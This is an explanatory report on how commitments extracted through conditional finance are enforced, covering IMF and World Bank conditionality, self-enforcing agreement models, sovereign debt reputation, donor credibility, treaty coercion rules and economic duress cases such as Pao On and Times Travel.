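# Enforceability of commitments extracted under financial leverage

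## What conditional finance is and what "enforceable" means

Conditional finance is money or access that one party gives another on terms that go beyond repayment. A lender may ask a government to cut its budget deficit, a donor may ask for a legal reform, and an investor or supplier may ask a company to adopt a safety practice. Making finance, aid or access depend on what the recipient does is usually called conditionality. Most research on it concerns loans to governments, especially those from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries struggling to cover their payments abroad, and the World Bank, which lends for development.

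In a hypothetical conditional loan, a development bank agrees to lend $300 million to Arven, a small oil exporter, in three payments of $100 million. The bank suspects that officials are stealing from the state oil company, so it wants independent audits. Arven's parliament must pass a law creating an audit office before the bank pays anything. The bank will make the second payment six months later if the office has published the company's accounts, and the third a year after that if the office has published a new set. The first accounts come out three weeks late, but the bank decides that the delay does no harm and pays anyway.

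The bank is the provider, the party that controls the money or access, and Arven is the recipient. Each $100 million instalment is a tranche, which the provider pays only if the recipient has met the conditions or the provider has waived them. The audit law is a prior action, a step the recipient must complete before any money arrives. The bank granted a waiver when it paid despite the late accounts.

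The bank can ask for audits because it has financial leverage, which here means bargaining power that comes from controlling something the recipient needs. In corporate finance, the word usually refers to debt. A provider's leverage depends on the recipient's outside option, which is its best alternative if the provider cuts it off. If bond investors would lend Arven the same $300 million at the same interest rate without asking for audits, the bank has almost no leverage, however large its loan.

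### Promises and triggers

The word "condition" covers two easily confused legal devices, promises and triggers. A promise gives the recipient a duty, and failing to perform it is a breach. A trigger only determines whether the provider has to make the next payment.

American contract law distinguishes conditions from promises. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of that law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, defines a condition as an uncertain event that must happen before a party's duty to perform falls due. In one illustration, a shipowner agrees to carry a merchant's cargo to Portsmouth, and the merchant promises to pay on condition that the ship sails there directly. The ship stops at another port on the way. The merchant owes nothing, but has no claim against the shipowner, who never promised a direct voyage. If the shipowner had promised one, the detour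 would also have been a breach.

Arven's terms so far are triggers. If the audit office publishes nothing, the bank keeps its second $100 million and Arven has broken no promise. If the agreement also required Arven to keep the office open until it had repaid the loan, closing the office in year five would be a breach, even though the bank had paid its last tranche long before. A promise can therefore still bind the recipient in law after the provider has nothing left to withhold, when a trigger no longer has any force.

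The line between a condition and a promise is not always clear. If a house sale depends on a bank approving the buyer's mortgage, the buyer does not promise that the bank will approve it, but under the Restatement a court will require the buyer to make reasonable efforts to get the approval. If a tenant waives a condition by agreeing to pay rent although the landlord has not cleared the premises as promised, the rent falls due, but the landlord must still clear the premises. By the same reasoning, a provider that waives a trigger does not automatically release the recipient from a promise to do what the trigger required. These rules govern private contracts in the United States, while other law governs loans between states and international lenders.

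IMF conditions are triggers almost by design. Under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, which the Executive Board adopted in 2002 and which still apply, a loan arrangement is a decision of the Board, not an international agreement, and the documents are to avoid contractual language. The borrowing government sets out its plans in a letter of intent. If it misses a target, it breaches no agreement with the IMF, but it can lose access to the next payment. It must still repay what it has already borrowed.

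Some triggers are stronger than others. The IMF's performance criteria are measurable targets, such as a ceiling on government borrowing, and missing one interrupts payment unless the Board grants a waiver. The Board may grant one only if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, because the miss was minor or temporary or the government has corrected it. Structural benchmarks are reform measures, such as a plan to restructure banks. Missing one requires no waiver, but the Board considers the miss when it reviews the whole programme, normally every six months. The guidelines also allow a floating tranche, which has no fixed date and which the IMF pays when the country completes the reform attached to it.

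### Two senses of "enforceable"

A commitment is legally enforceable if a court or arbitrator can order the recipient to perform it or to pay damages for breaking it. That requires a promise, a tribunal with authority over the recipient, and a remedy that is useful to the provider. Arven's bank might win its case over the closed audit office and still struggle to prove its losses from the closure, especially if Arven was repaying on time.

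A commitment is self-enforcing if the recipient keeps it because breaking it would leave the recipient worse off. In Telser's (1987) *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, such an agreement lasts only as long as each side believes it is better off continuing than ending it. No third party judges whether a violation has occurred or sets damages. The injured side can only end the agreement, so each side compares what it would gain by cheating with the future benefits it would lose once the other found out.

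Closing the audit office might be worth $40 million to Arven's government, and the bank might respond by withholding a $100 million tranche offered on cheap terms. The government would then keep the office open only if borrowing that money from this bank instead of another lender saved it more than $40 million. Once the last tranche is paid, the bank can no longer withhold that saving, and the government has to weigh the $40 million against losses such as a worse reputation or a refusal the next time it needs a loan.

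According to the casebook, "Self-help is typically vastly cheaper than a lawsuit." A provider can withhold money without going to court, but only if some of it is still unpaid, so the timing of payments matters a lot. In *The changing nature of IMF conditionality*, Polak (1991), a former head of research at the IMF, described a lending scheme for poor countries that paid a single instalment each year. The IMF had no leverage between one payment and the negotiation of the next year's terms, and the two sides often took many months to agree. A sister scheme that paid every six months against performance criteria had better results, although the IMF also reserved it for countries from which it expected more.

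A provider may not always benefit from having both kinds of enforcement. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan argue that courts and self-enforcement sometimes work against each other in agreements between states, and that some agreements work best with little or no outside coercion. They draw on studies of individual contracting, which offer some evidence that coercive penalties can crowd out voluntary cooperation. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not extend it to every agreement.

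### A short history of conditional lending

The IMF began by lending without policy conditions. In the talks before its founding at Bretton Woods in 1944, British negotiators wanted countries to be able to borrow automatically, while the Americans wanted a board to approve each loan. The Americans largely prevailed. The founding articles let members use the IMF's money "under adequate safeguards", and *Interpreting and Amending the IMF Mandate, 1944–2011* (Boughton, 2024) shows how the Board built conditionality on that vague phrase. In 1947 the Board decided that it could reject a request, postpone it or accept it subject to conditions. France, the first borrower, nevertheless received its money that year with only a repayment schedule attached.

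In 1952 the IMF introduced the stand-by arrangement, which assures a country that it can draw up to a set sum over a set period. According to the IMF's *Lending for Adjustment and Growth*, a chapter of its official history, the early arrangements typically ran for six months and carried no policy conditions. The IMF then added the modern controls gradually. In 1954 Peru agreed not to draw if it changed its policy on intervening in the currency market. In 1956 the IMF split Chile's borrowing into instalments, with a limit for every 30 days. In 1957 Paraguay accepted ceilings on government spending and on the central bank's domestic assets. Breaking them would have ended its automatic right to draw, but it stayed within them. In September 1958 the IMF temporarily withheld a scheduled payment from Bolivia, the first country to be refused one for failing to carry out its agreed policies.

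Rich borrowers got easier terms. In 1967 the IMF let the United Kingdom draw its entire loan whenever it liked, with no review of its policies. Several directors from developing countries said they hoped for equally generous terms, and the Board wrote its first formal guidelines on loan conditions the following year. Strict conditions became the norm only later. They covered about a quarter of the IMF's payments in the late 1970s and about 60 percent in the early 1980s.

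The World Bank, meanwhile, had mostly financed projects such as roads and power plants. In 1980 it began to make structural adjustment loans, which gave governments general financial support in return for economy-wide reforms in areas like trade, prices and public spending. According to the World Bank's *First Structural Adjustment Loan approved*, the first was $200 million to Turkey in March 1980, and the Bank reviewed Turkey's progress that October before the final tranche. The lists of conditions grew, from 32 for an early loan to Senegal to an average of 56 per loan by 1990 (Best 2014, *What came before*).

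The World Bank expected to support each country's adjustment for three to five years, but it often continued for far longer. Easterly (2004), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, counted the adjustment loans that the IMF and the World Bank made between 1980 and 1999. The 20 countries with the most loans received an average of 19 each, and Côte d'Ivoire received 26. Having already received many loans did not make a country less likely to get another.

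Other providers took up the same tools. Donor governments attach conditions to aid, some requiring reforms and others requiring the recipient to buy the donor's goods. The European Union attaches policy conditions to loans for member states in financial trouble, and it requires countries to meet democratic and economic standards and adopt EU law before they join. Membership is an unusual reward because the EU grants it all at once rather than in tranches. Governments that rescued banks in the 2008 financial crisis asked for concessions such as limits on executive pay.

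The newest cases involve companies that build the largest AI models, which need enormous amounts of capital and compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run the models). In these cases, the company receiving the compute may also be the one paying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Musk has written that SpaceX may take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the contract contains such a clause. Even without one, SpaceX could withdraw on 90 days' notice without proving a breach.

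### Compliance and persistence

Telser opens his chapter with a passage from Machiavelli, who wrote that a prudent ruler ought not to keep faith when doing so is against his interest and "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist." Every conditional loan raises the same worry. The recipient promised because it needed the money, so it may not keep the promise once its economic position improves.

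This report distinguishes compliance, which means that the recipient does what it promised while money is still flowing, from persistence, which means that the policy stays in place afterwards. Reports on conditional lending often conflate the two. Arven can comply perfectly, collect all $300 million, and abolish its audit office the next spring. That would be a reversal, the undoing of a promised policy after the recipient has carried it out. A provider that looks only at whether it paid each tranche would still record the loan as a success.

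"Afterwards" can also mean two things. Payments may end while the recipient is still poor and expects to borrow again, in which case the provider keeps some hold over it. Or the recipient's outside option may improve, perhaps halfway through the loan, because oil prices rise or another lender appears. Then the provider's hold weakens even with tranches still unpaid. This happened with the IMF's industrial-country borrowers. They accounted for more than half of the use of its money in its first two decades, and the United Kingdom and Italy still took large loans in 1977. By 1991, Polak wrote, industrial countries no longer felt any need for IMF money, since capital markets and European institutions would lend to them. Many of Easterly's heavy users, by contrast, kept borrowing, so they provide little evidence of what happens to promises once a country no longer needs loans.

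Ownership, the recipient's own wish to carry out a policy, makes it harder to tell whether a loan influenced that policy. India, for example, designed an adjustment programme and put it into effect before it asked the IMF for a loan in 1982. If such a policy lasts, the loan may have had little to do with it. A case tests the lender's power only if the government would have chosen a different policy without the loan.

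## When it pays a recipient to keep its promise

Arven's government does not want its audit office and would close it immediately if the bank stopped caring about it. Suppose the bank has replaced its three tranches with a cheap credit line that it renews every year, indefinitely, as long as the office stays open. Borrowing the same money elsewhere would cost the government $10 million more a year. Keeping the office open costs it $5 million a year, mostly in oil money that officials can no longer divert. Telser's idea of a self-enforcing agreement gives a way to work out whether the government will keep the office open.

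### The most a promise can cost

Let c be the yearly cost of keeping the promise, and b the yearly value of the credit line minus that of the outside option. For Arven, c is $5 million and b is $10 million. A breach is permanent, so closing the office saves the government c every year. The bank has one chance to respond. With probability p, it permanently stops lending to Arven, starting the following year. Otherwise, it keeps lending. Here p is the probability that the bank both detects the breach and punishes it, so a bank that detects every breach but punishes only four in five has a p of 0.8.

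The last quantity is the discount factor δ (delta), the weight the government puts on next year's money compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today and a dollar the year after as 81 cents.

A government that keeps its promise gets b − c every year. With discounting, that stream is worth

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − δ)

A government that breaks its promise gets the full b this year. From next year it still gets b with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it falls back on its outside option, which counts as zero. Its total is

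b + (1 − p) × δb / (1 − δ)

Keeping the promise pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiply both by 1 − δ, and the comparison becomes

b − c ≥ (1 − δ)b + (1 − p)δb

The right-hand side simplifies to b − δpb, which leaves

**c ≤ δ × p × b**

Keeping a promise therefore pays only if its yearly cost is no more than the yearly value of the flow, reduced to account for the chance that the provider lets a breach pass and for the year's delay before any punishment starts. The table applies this limit to Arven, with δ at 0.9 and amounts in millions of dollars a year.

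| Situation | b | p | Limit on c | Promise costing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original credit line | 10 | 0.8 | 7.2 | Kept |
| A new lender offers better terms than before | 6 | 0.8 | 4.32 | Broken |
| The bank becomes more lenient | 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Broken |
| After a known last payment | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Broken |

The audit office's cost to the government and how much the government likes it are the same in every row. With the other values unchanged, the government keeps its promise as long as b is at least about 6.9 or p is at least about 0.56.

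These results depend on the bank deciding only once. If it reviewed the breach every year, with the same chance p of cutting Arven off each time, the limit would rise to δpb / (1 − δ + δp). The lenient bank could then enforce a promise costing up to 8.2, and even with the new lender in the market the limit would be 5.3, just enough to keep the office open. Repeated reviews can therefore make up for much of the effect of leniency, but not for a small b, because the limit never exceeds b however often the provider reviews the breach.

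A known last payment works differently because the incentive to keep the promise stays at full strength until that payment arrives, then disappears. Suppose the bank announces that the credit line will end after year five. In year four, closing the office would still save $5 million and put next year's $10 million at risk, so the limit is still 7.2. Once the government has the year-five money, it has no further payment to lose and the limit is zero. A recipient can also bring the last payment forward itself, as Chad did in 2008 when it repaid its World Bank pipeline loans early.

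A known end date does even more damage to ordinary lending. In *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986) reasoned backwards from the final period. Nobody would repay then, since no future lending would be at stake, so nobody would lend money due in that period. The threat of exclusion from future loans would then not deter default in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A provider of conditional money can avoid this problem by paying only after the recipient has performed, as with a prior action. This secures the performance but does not make the policy last.

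Recipients may want their own promises to be enforceable. Sachs (1988), in *Conditionality, Debt Relief, and the Developing Country Debt Crisis*, imagined an impatient government that could borrow $100 million at 10 percent for a project returning $120 million. Investing the loan would leave it $10 million after repayment next year, worth about $8 million to it today, while spending the loan at once would be worth $100 million. It would therefore spend the loan and default, and private lenders would foresee this and lend nothing. If an outside body could hold the government to its promise to invest, it would get the loan and be about $8 million better off.

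### Delivered goods and rented access

Only benefits the provider can still withhold count towards b. Suppose a manufacturer sells Arven a gas turbine that saves it $10 million a year, and gets a promise in return. Once the turbine is running, the savings continue whether or not Arven keeps its word, so b is zero. If the manufacturer leases the turbine and can remove it or switch it off, b is $10 million, as with the credit line. Many sales fall between these two cases. If only the manufacturer makes the spare parts, and the turbine would save $3 million less a year without them, b is 3 and the limit is 2.16.

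Eaton and colleagues describe a model in which a tenant farmer who absconds without paying rent must leave the land behind and can find no other land to farm. A borrower who absconds, by contrast, takes the money along. Machinery that wears out falls between the two, because a country that seizes a foreign investor's equipment may be unable to replace it without that investor's help.

If the provider has left something valuable behind, the recipient can gain leverage over the provider. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarise the theory, a multinational company starts with more bargaining power, but power shifts to the host government as the company's assets become hostages. The government can then impose new terms, from higher taxes to seizure. For example, a mining company can demand low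 taxes before it digs, but the government can raise them afterwards because the company cannot move the mine.

*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990; final version 1994) models foreign investment as a repeated game. Each year, a company invests, the project produces output, and the host government decides whether to respect the agreed split or take everything. The company's only sanction is to stop investing. The government therefore respects the contract only if its share this year, plus the discounted value of its future shares, is at least as large as this year's whole output.

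In one of their examples, an investment of 1 produces either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so the average profit is 1. Suppose the company gives up all of that profit by letting the government keep 2 in every good year. In a good year, the government can either seize all 4 or keep 2 and receive an average of 1 a year afterward. If δ is the government's discount factor, that future income is worth δ / (1 − δ), which makes up for the 2 it forgoes only if δ is at least two-thirds. A less patient government would seize the output even though the company was making no profit.

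The company can respond by investing less, which makes seizure less tempting. Thomas and Worrall show that it can do better by starting small and holding back the government's share, so that the government always has more to gain later. Investment then rises over time. The company cannot postpone payment for ever, because eventually it would owe so much that it would rather walk away than pay. Within that limit, the same reasoning favours making later loan tranches larger. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical and petrochemical companies have long done something similar, building in stages against their engineers' preferences so that they had something new to offer when governments pressed them.

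A donor that cuts off aid as punishment can also lose its leverage. In 1962 Sri Lanka nationalised the fuel-distribution facilities of three American oil companies. The United States suspended aid the next year under the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required this response to uncompensated seizures. With its aid already stopped, the Sri Lankan government had "nothing further to lose", as Thomas and Worrall put it, and it nationalised nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities. After similar experiences in Peru and Bolivia, the United States effectively dropped the amendment in 1973.

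The obsolescing bargain does not always hold. Thomas and Worrall report that at least 1,535 firms had to give up investments in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, but they count no major expropriations after 1978. Researchers have also questioned whether the theory fits manufacturing. In Mexico's car industry, for example, local businesses came to depend on the foreign companies and lobbied for them. In *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, Sauvant and Wells (2021) argue that investment treaties now make it harder for governments to renegotiate. This gives courts a role in enforcement that these models assume they cannot have.

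### Sovereign debt and the value of a good name

Economists have debated what makes a recipient keep its promise mostly in the context of sovereign debt, where creditors can rarely seize the borrowing government's assets. In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) argued that governments repay because defaulting would shut them out of future loans. A country whose crops sometimes fail can borrow in bad years and repay in good ones. If it defaults, it keeps the money it owed this year but has no credit when the crops next fail. Lenders can safely lend up to the amount at which the gain from defaulting equals the cost of exclusion.

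The safe amount varies with b. A country whose income swings widely but predictably has more to lose from exclusion, so lenders can lend it more. The threat of exclusion has no effect on a country that plans to borrow for some years and then never again, and little effect on a fast-growing country that expects to outgrow its need for loans. Countries can also deliberately reduce b by accumulating reserves or, in Eaton and Gersovitz's example, building irrigation dams to protect against crop failure.

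Bulow and Rogoff's *Sovereign Debt* (1988, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1989) argued that the threat of exclusion from future loans cannot support lending at all. Their proof covers general patterns of income, but a country with alternating good and bad years illustrates it. Suppose the country borrows $100 million in each bad year and repays $110 million in each good one. In some good year it defaults and instead deposits $100 million abroad at 10 percent. In the next bad year it withdraws $110 million instead of borrowing $100 million, and in the next good year it deposits $100 million instead of repaying $110 million. It is $10 million better off every year, and it smooths its income just as well without needing a lender to trust it.

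The argument requires the defaulter to have somewhere safe to keep its savings. Eaton and Gersovitz had already noted that creditors might confiscate a defaulter's foreign assets and leave it holding gold, which earns no interest. Bulow and Rogoff agree that this would deter default, but they class it as a legal sanction rather than an effect of reputation. They also cite historical studies in which countries' access to credit did not seem to depend on their repayment records, although defaulters typically had to settle old debts before they could borrow again. On their account, creditors use their legal claims to bargain, and a country that persuades them to forgive some of its debt does not suffer for it later.

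Bulow and Rogoff's reasoning applies quite directly to conditional lending. They write that if lenders compete, the most that reputation can support is the real cost to the country of moving its business to other lenders. That cost is b. The IMF and the World Bank have leverage where competition is missing. It often is, because countries that turn to them in a debt crisis have, as Sachs notes, already failed the market's normal tests of creditworthiness. Bulow and Rogoff's argument implies that a threat to stop lending loses most of its force once ordinary lenders return.

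### Donors who cannot bear to cut aid

A provider that controls something valuable can still fail to enforce its conditions because it does not want to carry out the threat. Economists call one version of this the Samaritan's dilemma, after a 1975 essay by James Buchanan. According to the economics publication ProMarket, they often use the term for cases where a benefactor gives money to people in need and the recipients do not use it to improve their situation.

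Suppose a donor values the relief its money brings to poor families in Arven at 12, and the good the same money would do elsewhere at 9. The donor would also like Arven to keep its audit office, and threatens to leave if the office closes. Closing the office would leave the families as poor as before, so the donor would still prefer to stay. Arven's government can predict this, so it treats p as zero and closes the office. The donor's threat is time-inconsistent, meaning that it made sense when the donor made it but no longer makes sense when the time comes to act on it.

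Svensson modelled this problem in *When is foreign aid policy credible* (1997; journal version 2000) and found preliminary support for the model in the data. Donors send aid partly according to the needs of the poor, so recipients have less reason to reduce those needs. Conditions help only if the donor can bind itself to pay more when things go well than when they go badly. One of his remedies is to hand part of the budget to an agency that is less averse to poverty. In the example, an agency that valued relief in Arven at 8 would prefer to take the money elsewhere. The government would know this and keep the office open, so the agency would stay and the families would keep their aid.

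Compassion may not be enough to explain why donors stay. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to Buchanan's original model and concludes that the dilemma also depends on how much the Samaritan dislikes helping someone who does not reciprocate. If a donor's resentment of Arven's breach reduced the value of staying by 4, from 12 to 8, the donor would leave, because leaving is worth 9.

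Donors also have less noble reasons to keep paying. Once an agency has committed money to a country, it usually has no other use for it, so the 9 in the example is closer to zero. In *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006), Svensson cites interviews at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, where many country departments paid out as much as 40 percent of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle. His data on 200 adjustment programmes show no link between a government's reforms and the share of committed money it received. He proposes committing one pot of money to a group of countries and dividing it according to their relative performance, so that paying a country that broke its promise would mean taking money from one that kept its promise. *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2014) instead proposes giving the donor transfers that depend on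 its policy, so that it has a reason to carry out its threats.

A lender that cuts off a borrower may also lose the money it has already lent. *Reputation Debt and Policy Conditionality* (2016) models how a government with no interest in reform can exploit this. The government reforms at first, which earns it a good reputation and more loans. Once its debt is large enough, it stops reforming, knowing that the lender will keep lending to protect what it is owed. Eaton and colleagues describe a related model by Hellwig, in which a borrower spends its credit faster because it expects the lender to keep lending to recover its earlier loans. In both models p falls as the loan grows, so a bigger programme can have weaker conditions.

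### What the inequality leaves out

The easiest omission to fix is ownership, the government's own benefit from the reform. If Arven's government gains w a year from honest accounts, the office's net cost is c − w, and the condition becomes c − w ≤ δpb. If w is 2, the net cost is 3, and the government keeps its promise in both the new-lender and lenient-bank cases. If w exceeds c, the government will keep the office even without a bank.

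Debt can also weaken a government's incentive to keep its promises. Sachs argues that a deeply indebted government has little reason to adopt even good policies, because much of each extra dollar it earns goes to foreign creditors. In effect, a large debt lowers w. He concludes that forgiving part of the debt could improve compliance enough to raise the total that creditors get back.

A policy may also be expensive to undo. If closing the office costs the government a one-off k, in redundancy payments or street protests, the limit rises by (1 − δ)k. The office then stays open after the last payment if k is at least 50, ten times the office's yearly cost. This is probably the most important correction to the table, because a provider can influence the limit in the last row, which would otherwise be zero, by choosing reforms that create their own defenders, as foreign investment did among Mexico's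 car businesses. Svensson expects that reforms with neither such defenders nor a strong commitment behind them "can, and likely will, be reversed at the end of the program."

The inequality also treats the recipient as a single person. In Arven, the finance ministry gains from the cheap credit, while officials at the state oil company lose from the audits. If the finance minister decides alone, c is close to zero for her and she will keep the office for a small benefit. If the oil officials decide, b is close to zero for them and no realistic credit line will be enough. A provider can therefore offer a country far more than it loses from a reform and still fail, because the benefits go to people who do not make the decision. Svensson makes a similar point about aid for the poor, who are not the constituency that most recipient governments must satisfy.

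The risk of losing office through an election or coup shortens a government's horizon. If a government has a one-in-three chance of losing office each year, and cares nothing for what happens afterwards, its δ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the limit on the original credit line falls from 7.2 to 4.8, so it breaks the promise. Sachs thinks many governments sign programmes in roughly this position: a fragile regime may not survive a recession that the IMF considers acceptable for the sake of later growth, but neither side says so because that would block the agreement. A new government may also value the policy differently. Thomas and Worrall list Cuba, Chile, Angola and Tanzania among the countries where expropriation followed a change of regime or independence. But turnover can help the provider if it brings in a government that wants the reform.

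Finally, third parties may also punish a broken promise. Suppose they would impose a loss of r a year on the government, with the same probability p as the bank's cut-off. The limit becomes δp(b + r), and an r of 1 would be enough to save the audit office after the new lender arrives. After the last payment, r would be the only deterrent and would need to be about 6.9. Cole and Kehoe built a model along these lines in answer to Bulow and Rogoff. They show that reputation can support large amounts of debt if breaking faith with lenders makes a government look untrustworthy in its other relationships. Bulow and Rogoff had allowed for similar penalties, such as a trade war set off by a default, but they held that borrowing could then be no larger than the damage from the trade war would justify.

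The size of r depends on whether other parties care about the broken promise, and a missed repayment probably alarms them more than a closed audit office would. Chile's experience shows that the effect can be strong but slow. Eaton and Gersovitz recount that the United States had trouble enforcing a credit embargo after Chile unilaterally rescheduled its debts in the early 1970s. But as Chile's economy deteriorated, even the Soviet Union reportedly would not help until the World Bank had reopened credit to Chile.

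## What courts and treaties will enforce

Once Arven has received its last payment, the bank has nothing left to withhold, so it might turn to a court to keep the audit office open. But a court can enforce only the government's legal obligations. Governments that borrow from the IMF are not legally bound to meet its conditions, and both they and the IMF have reasons to prefer that.

### Why IMF conditions are not contracts

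The IMF's rule that its arrangements "are not international agreements" is older than its current guidelines. Samson (1988), in *L'encadrement juridique de la conditionnalité des accords de confirmation*, traces it to 1968, when the Board told staff to avoid contractual language. In 1979 the Board stated explicitly that a stand-by arrangement is not an international agreement.

The rule was first meant to help borrowers. In an IMF (1989) oral history, Joseph Gold, the former head of its legal department, recalled that the lawyers clarified the point so that the United Kingdom could borrow without violating a contract or treaty if it missed a target, which the British wanted to avoid. Samson, drawing largely on Gold's writings, adds reasons that apply to any government. A treaty might need ratification at home, where the opposition could accuse the government of signing away sovereignty. If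 a world recession then pushed the programme off course, the government would have to argue about how much of the failure was its own fault, with its reputation for honouring treaties at stake.

The IMF gains too, because it can stop payment without proving a breach, since no arbitration tribunal hears disputes over its arrangements. Gold also feared that if letters of intent were binding, governments would promise as little as possible, in the vaguest terms. Samson doubts this, because he suspects that IMF economists largely shape the letters and because the IMF can refuse a vague one. He is more persuaded by the technical argument that the borrower may cancel the arrangement at any time, and that a promise one side can drop at will is not a contract in common law.

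Garcia disputes the IMF's position in *Understanding IMF stand-by arrangements from the perspective of international and domestic law*, which examines Venezuela's 1996 arrangement and argues that stand-by arrangements are international agreements. If they are, a government must follow its domestic legal procedures before entering one, so the dispute affects parliaments more than it affects the IMF's power to sue. Bantekas (2023), writing about non-binding agreements in general, argues in *Informal and Political Agreements as Sources of Obligation?* that states treat many of them as creating political obligations, even while denying that they are bound.

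IMF members have some binding duties. Diz's *The Conditions Attached to Adjustment Financing* distinguishes loan conditions from the obligations of membership, which include supplying economic data and repaying on time. Even these duties rarely go to court. According to *IMF Surveillance as a Non-Compliance Mechanism* (2024), international courts have played no significant role in monetary affairs, and the IMF relies on published assessments that can raise a country's borrowing costs.

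Private lenders can also give IMF conditions a legal force that they lack on their own. Samson reports that in 1984 the IMF and commercial banks tied IMF conditions to the rescheduling of more than 20 percent of what developing countries owed private banks. If a bank's contract requires the borrower to stay on track with its IMF programme, missing a target can put the borrower in default on the bank loan even if it breaches no obligation to the IMF.

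World Bank loan agreements, by contrast, are binding. Under the Bank's standard terms, the borrower's obligations hold even if its domestic law conflicts with them, and disputes go to a panel of three arbitrators. If the borrower fails to perform, the Bank can suspend payments, cancel whatever it has not yet paid out and eventually demand early repayment. Arven's promise to keep its audit office open until it had repaid the loan could go into such an agreement.

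But the arbitration clause does not itself authorise anyone to enforce an award against a member country, so the Bank would probably still rely on its power to withhold money. When it lends for policy reform, much of the programme is set out in a letter similar to the IMF's letter of intent, outside the binding text. If the government abandons that programme, the Bank may stop paying.

### Treaties signed under pressure

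A recipient that has made a binding promise may later argue that it had no real choice. For promises between states, the rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative, for example by threatening the negotiator. Article 52 voids a treaty procured by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

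Neither article mentions money. At the conference that drafted the convention, nineteen states, most of them developing countries, proposed defining force to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would expose a great many treaties to challenge. The sponsors agreed not to press for a vote, and in return the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning "pressure in any form, whether military, political, or economic" when one state uses it to coerce another into a treaty (United Nations, 1969).

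The declaration gives a borrower very little to use in court. It is part of the conference's Final Act, not the convention, and it attaches no consequence to a treaty signed under economic pressure. It covers pressure "by any State", which on its face leaves out the IMF, and it concerns the conclusion of treaties, which IMF arrangements are not supposed to be. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly recalled a duty to refrain from economic coercion, but only coercion aimed against another state's political independence or territorial integrity. The United Nations (1986) convention on treaties with international organisations repeats the rule on force without extending it to economic pressure.

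A treaty that a government signs in a debt crisis is normally valid, however desperate the government was, and it does not lapse when the crisis ends. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Hungary made this argument after abandoning a dam project that it had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977, citing the fall of communism and the project's shrinking economic value, among other changes. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. Finding a cheaper lender would be a much weaker ground for withdrawal, because it does not make the promised policy any harder to carry out.

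### Economic duress in private contracts

Private contract law is more willing to consider economic pressure. In English law, a party can cancel a contract for economic duress if the other side's illegitimate threat caused it to agree and it had no reasonable alternative. The contract is voidable, meaning it stands until the victim cancels it. American law has a similar test.

*Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979), a Hong Kong case that went to the Privy Council in London, shows how hard the last two steps can be to prove. The Paos had agreed to sell their company for shares in another company, and to keep most of those shares for about a year. They then refused to complete the sale unless the buyer's main shareholders, the Laus, guaranteed them against a fall in the share price. The Laus could have sued to force completion, but they decided that the risk was small and that a public dispute would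 do more damage, so they gave the guarantee. The price fell heavily, and the Privy Council held the Laus to the guarantee. To decide whether someone was coerced, Lord Scarman suggested asking whether they protested, had another course open such as a legal remedy, received independent advice, and tried to escape the contract afterwards.

The meaning of "illegitimate" was the main issue in *Universe Tankships* (House of Lords, 1982). An international federation of transport unions had a ship blocked in a Welsh port, with tug crews refusing to move it until the owner met demands that included paying $6,480 into the federation's welfare fund. The federation accepted that the owner had no practical choice, and the owner got the welfare payment back. Lord Scarman dissented on the result, but his analysis, which considered the nature of both the threat and the demand, became influential. A threat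 to do something lawful can therefore amount to duress. A blackmailer, for example, may be free to publish a true story but is not entitled to demand money for keeping quiet.

The UK Supreme Court kept that possibility narrow in *Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines* (2021). Times Travel was a small family agency that depended almost entirely on selling the airline's tickets. While agents were claiming unpaid commission, the airline gave notice ending their contracts, as it was entitled to do, and cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. It offered new contracts to agents that gave up their claims. Times Travel signed and later sued.

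All five judges ruled for the airline. The majority held that using a strong market position to drive a hard bargain is not enough for lawful-act duress, and that the few successful cases had involved reprehensible conduct, such as exploiting knowledge of a crime. Lord Burrows would have asked whether the airline had demanded the waiver in bad faith, without believing that it had a defence to the claims. He reached the same result because the airline did believe it had one.

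A threat to break an existing contract, by contrast, can amount to duress. In *Austin Instrument v Loral* (New York Court of Appeals, 1971), Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy and had hired Austin to supply some of the gears. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin threatened to stop deliveries under the first unless Loral paid higher prices and gave it all the gear orders for the second. Loral asked ten other approved manufacturers, but none could deliver in time. It gave in, and after the last delivery it told Austin that it would seek to recover the price increases. The court found duress by four votes to three.

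The same distinction decides most disputes between a lender and a borrower. Suppose a company has two weeks of cash left, and the only willing lender offers $50 million if the company gives it a veto over new products. The lender owes the company nothing, so its threat not to lend is lawful and the promise stands. Now suppose the lender has already agreed in writing to provide the $50 million but, the day before wages are due, refuses to send it unless the company adds the veto. That is close to Austin's threat, and the company could probably cancel the veto unless it had time to borrow elsewhere or get a court order.

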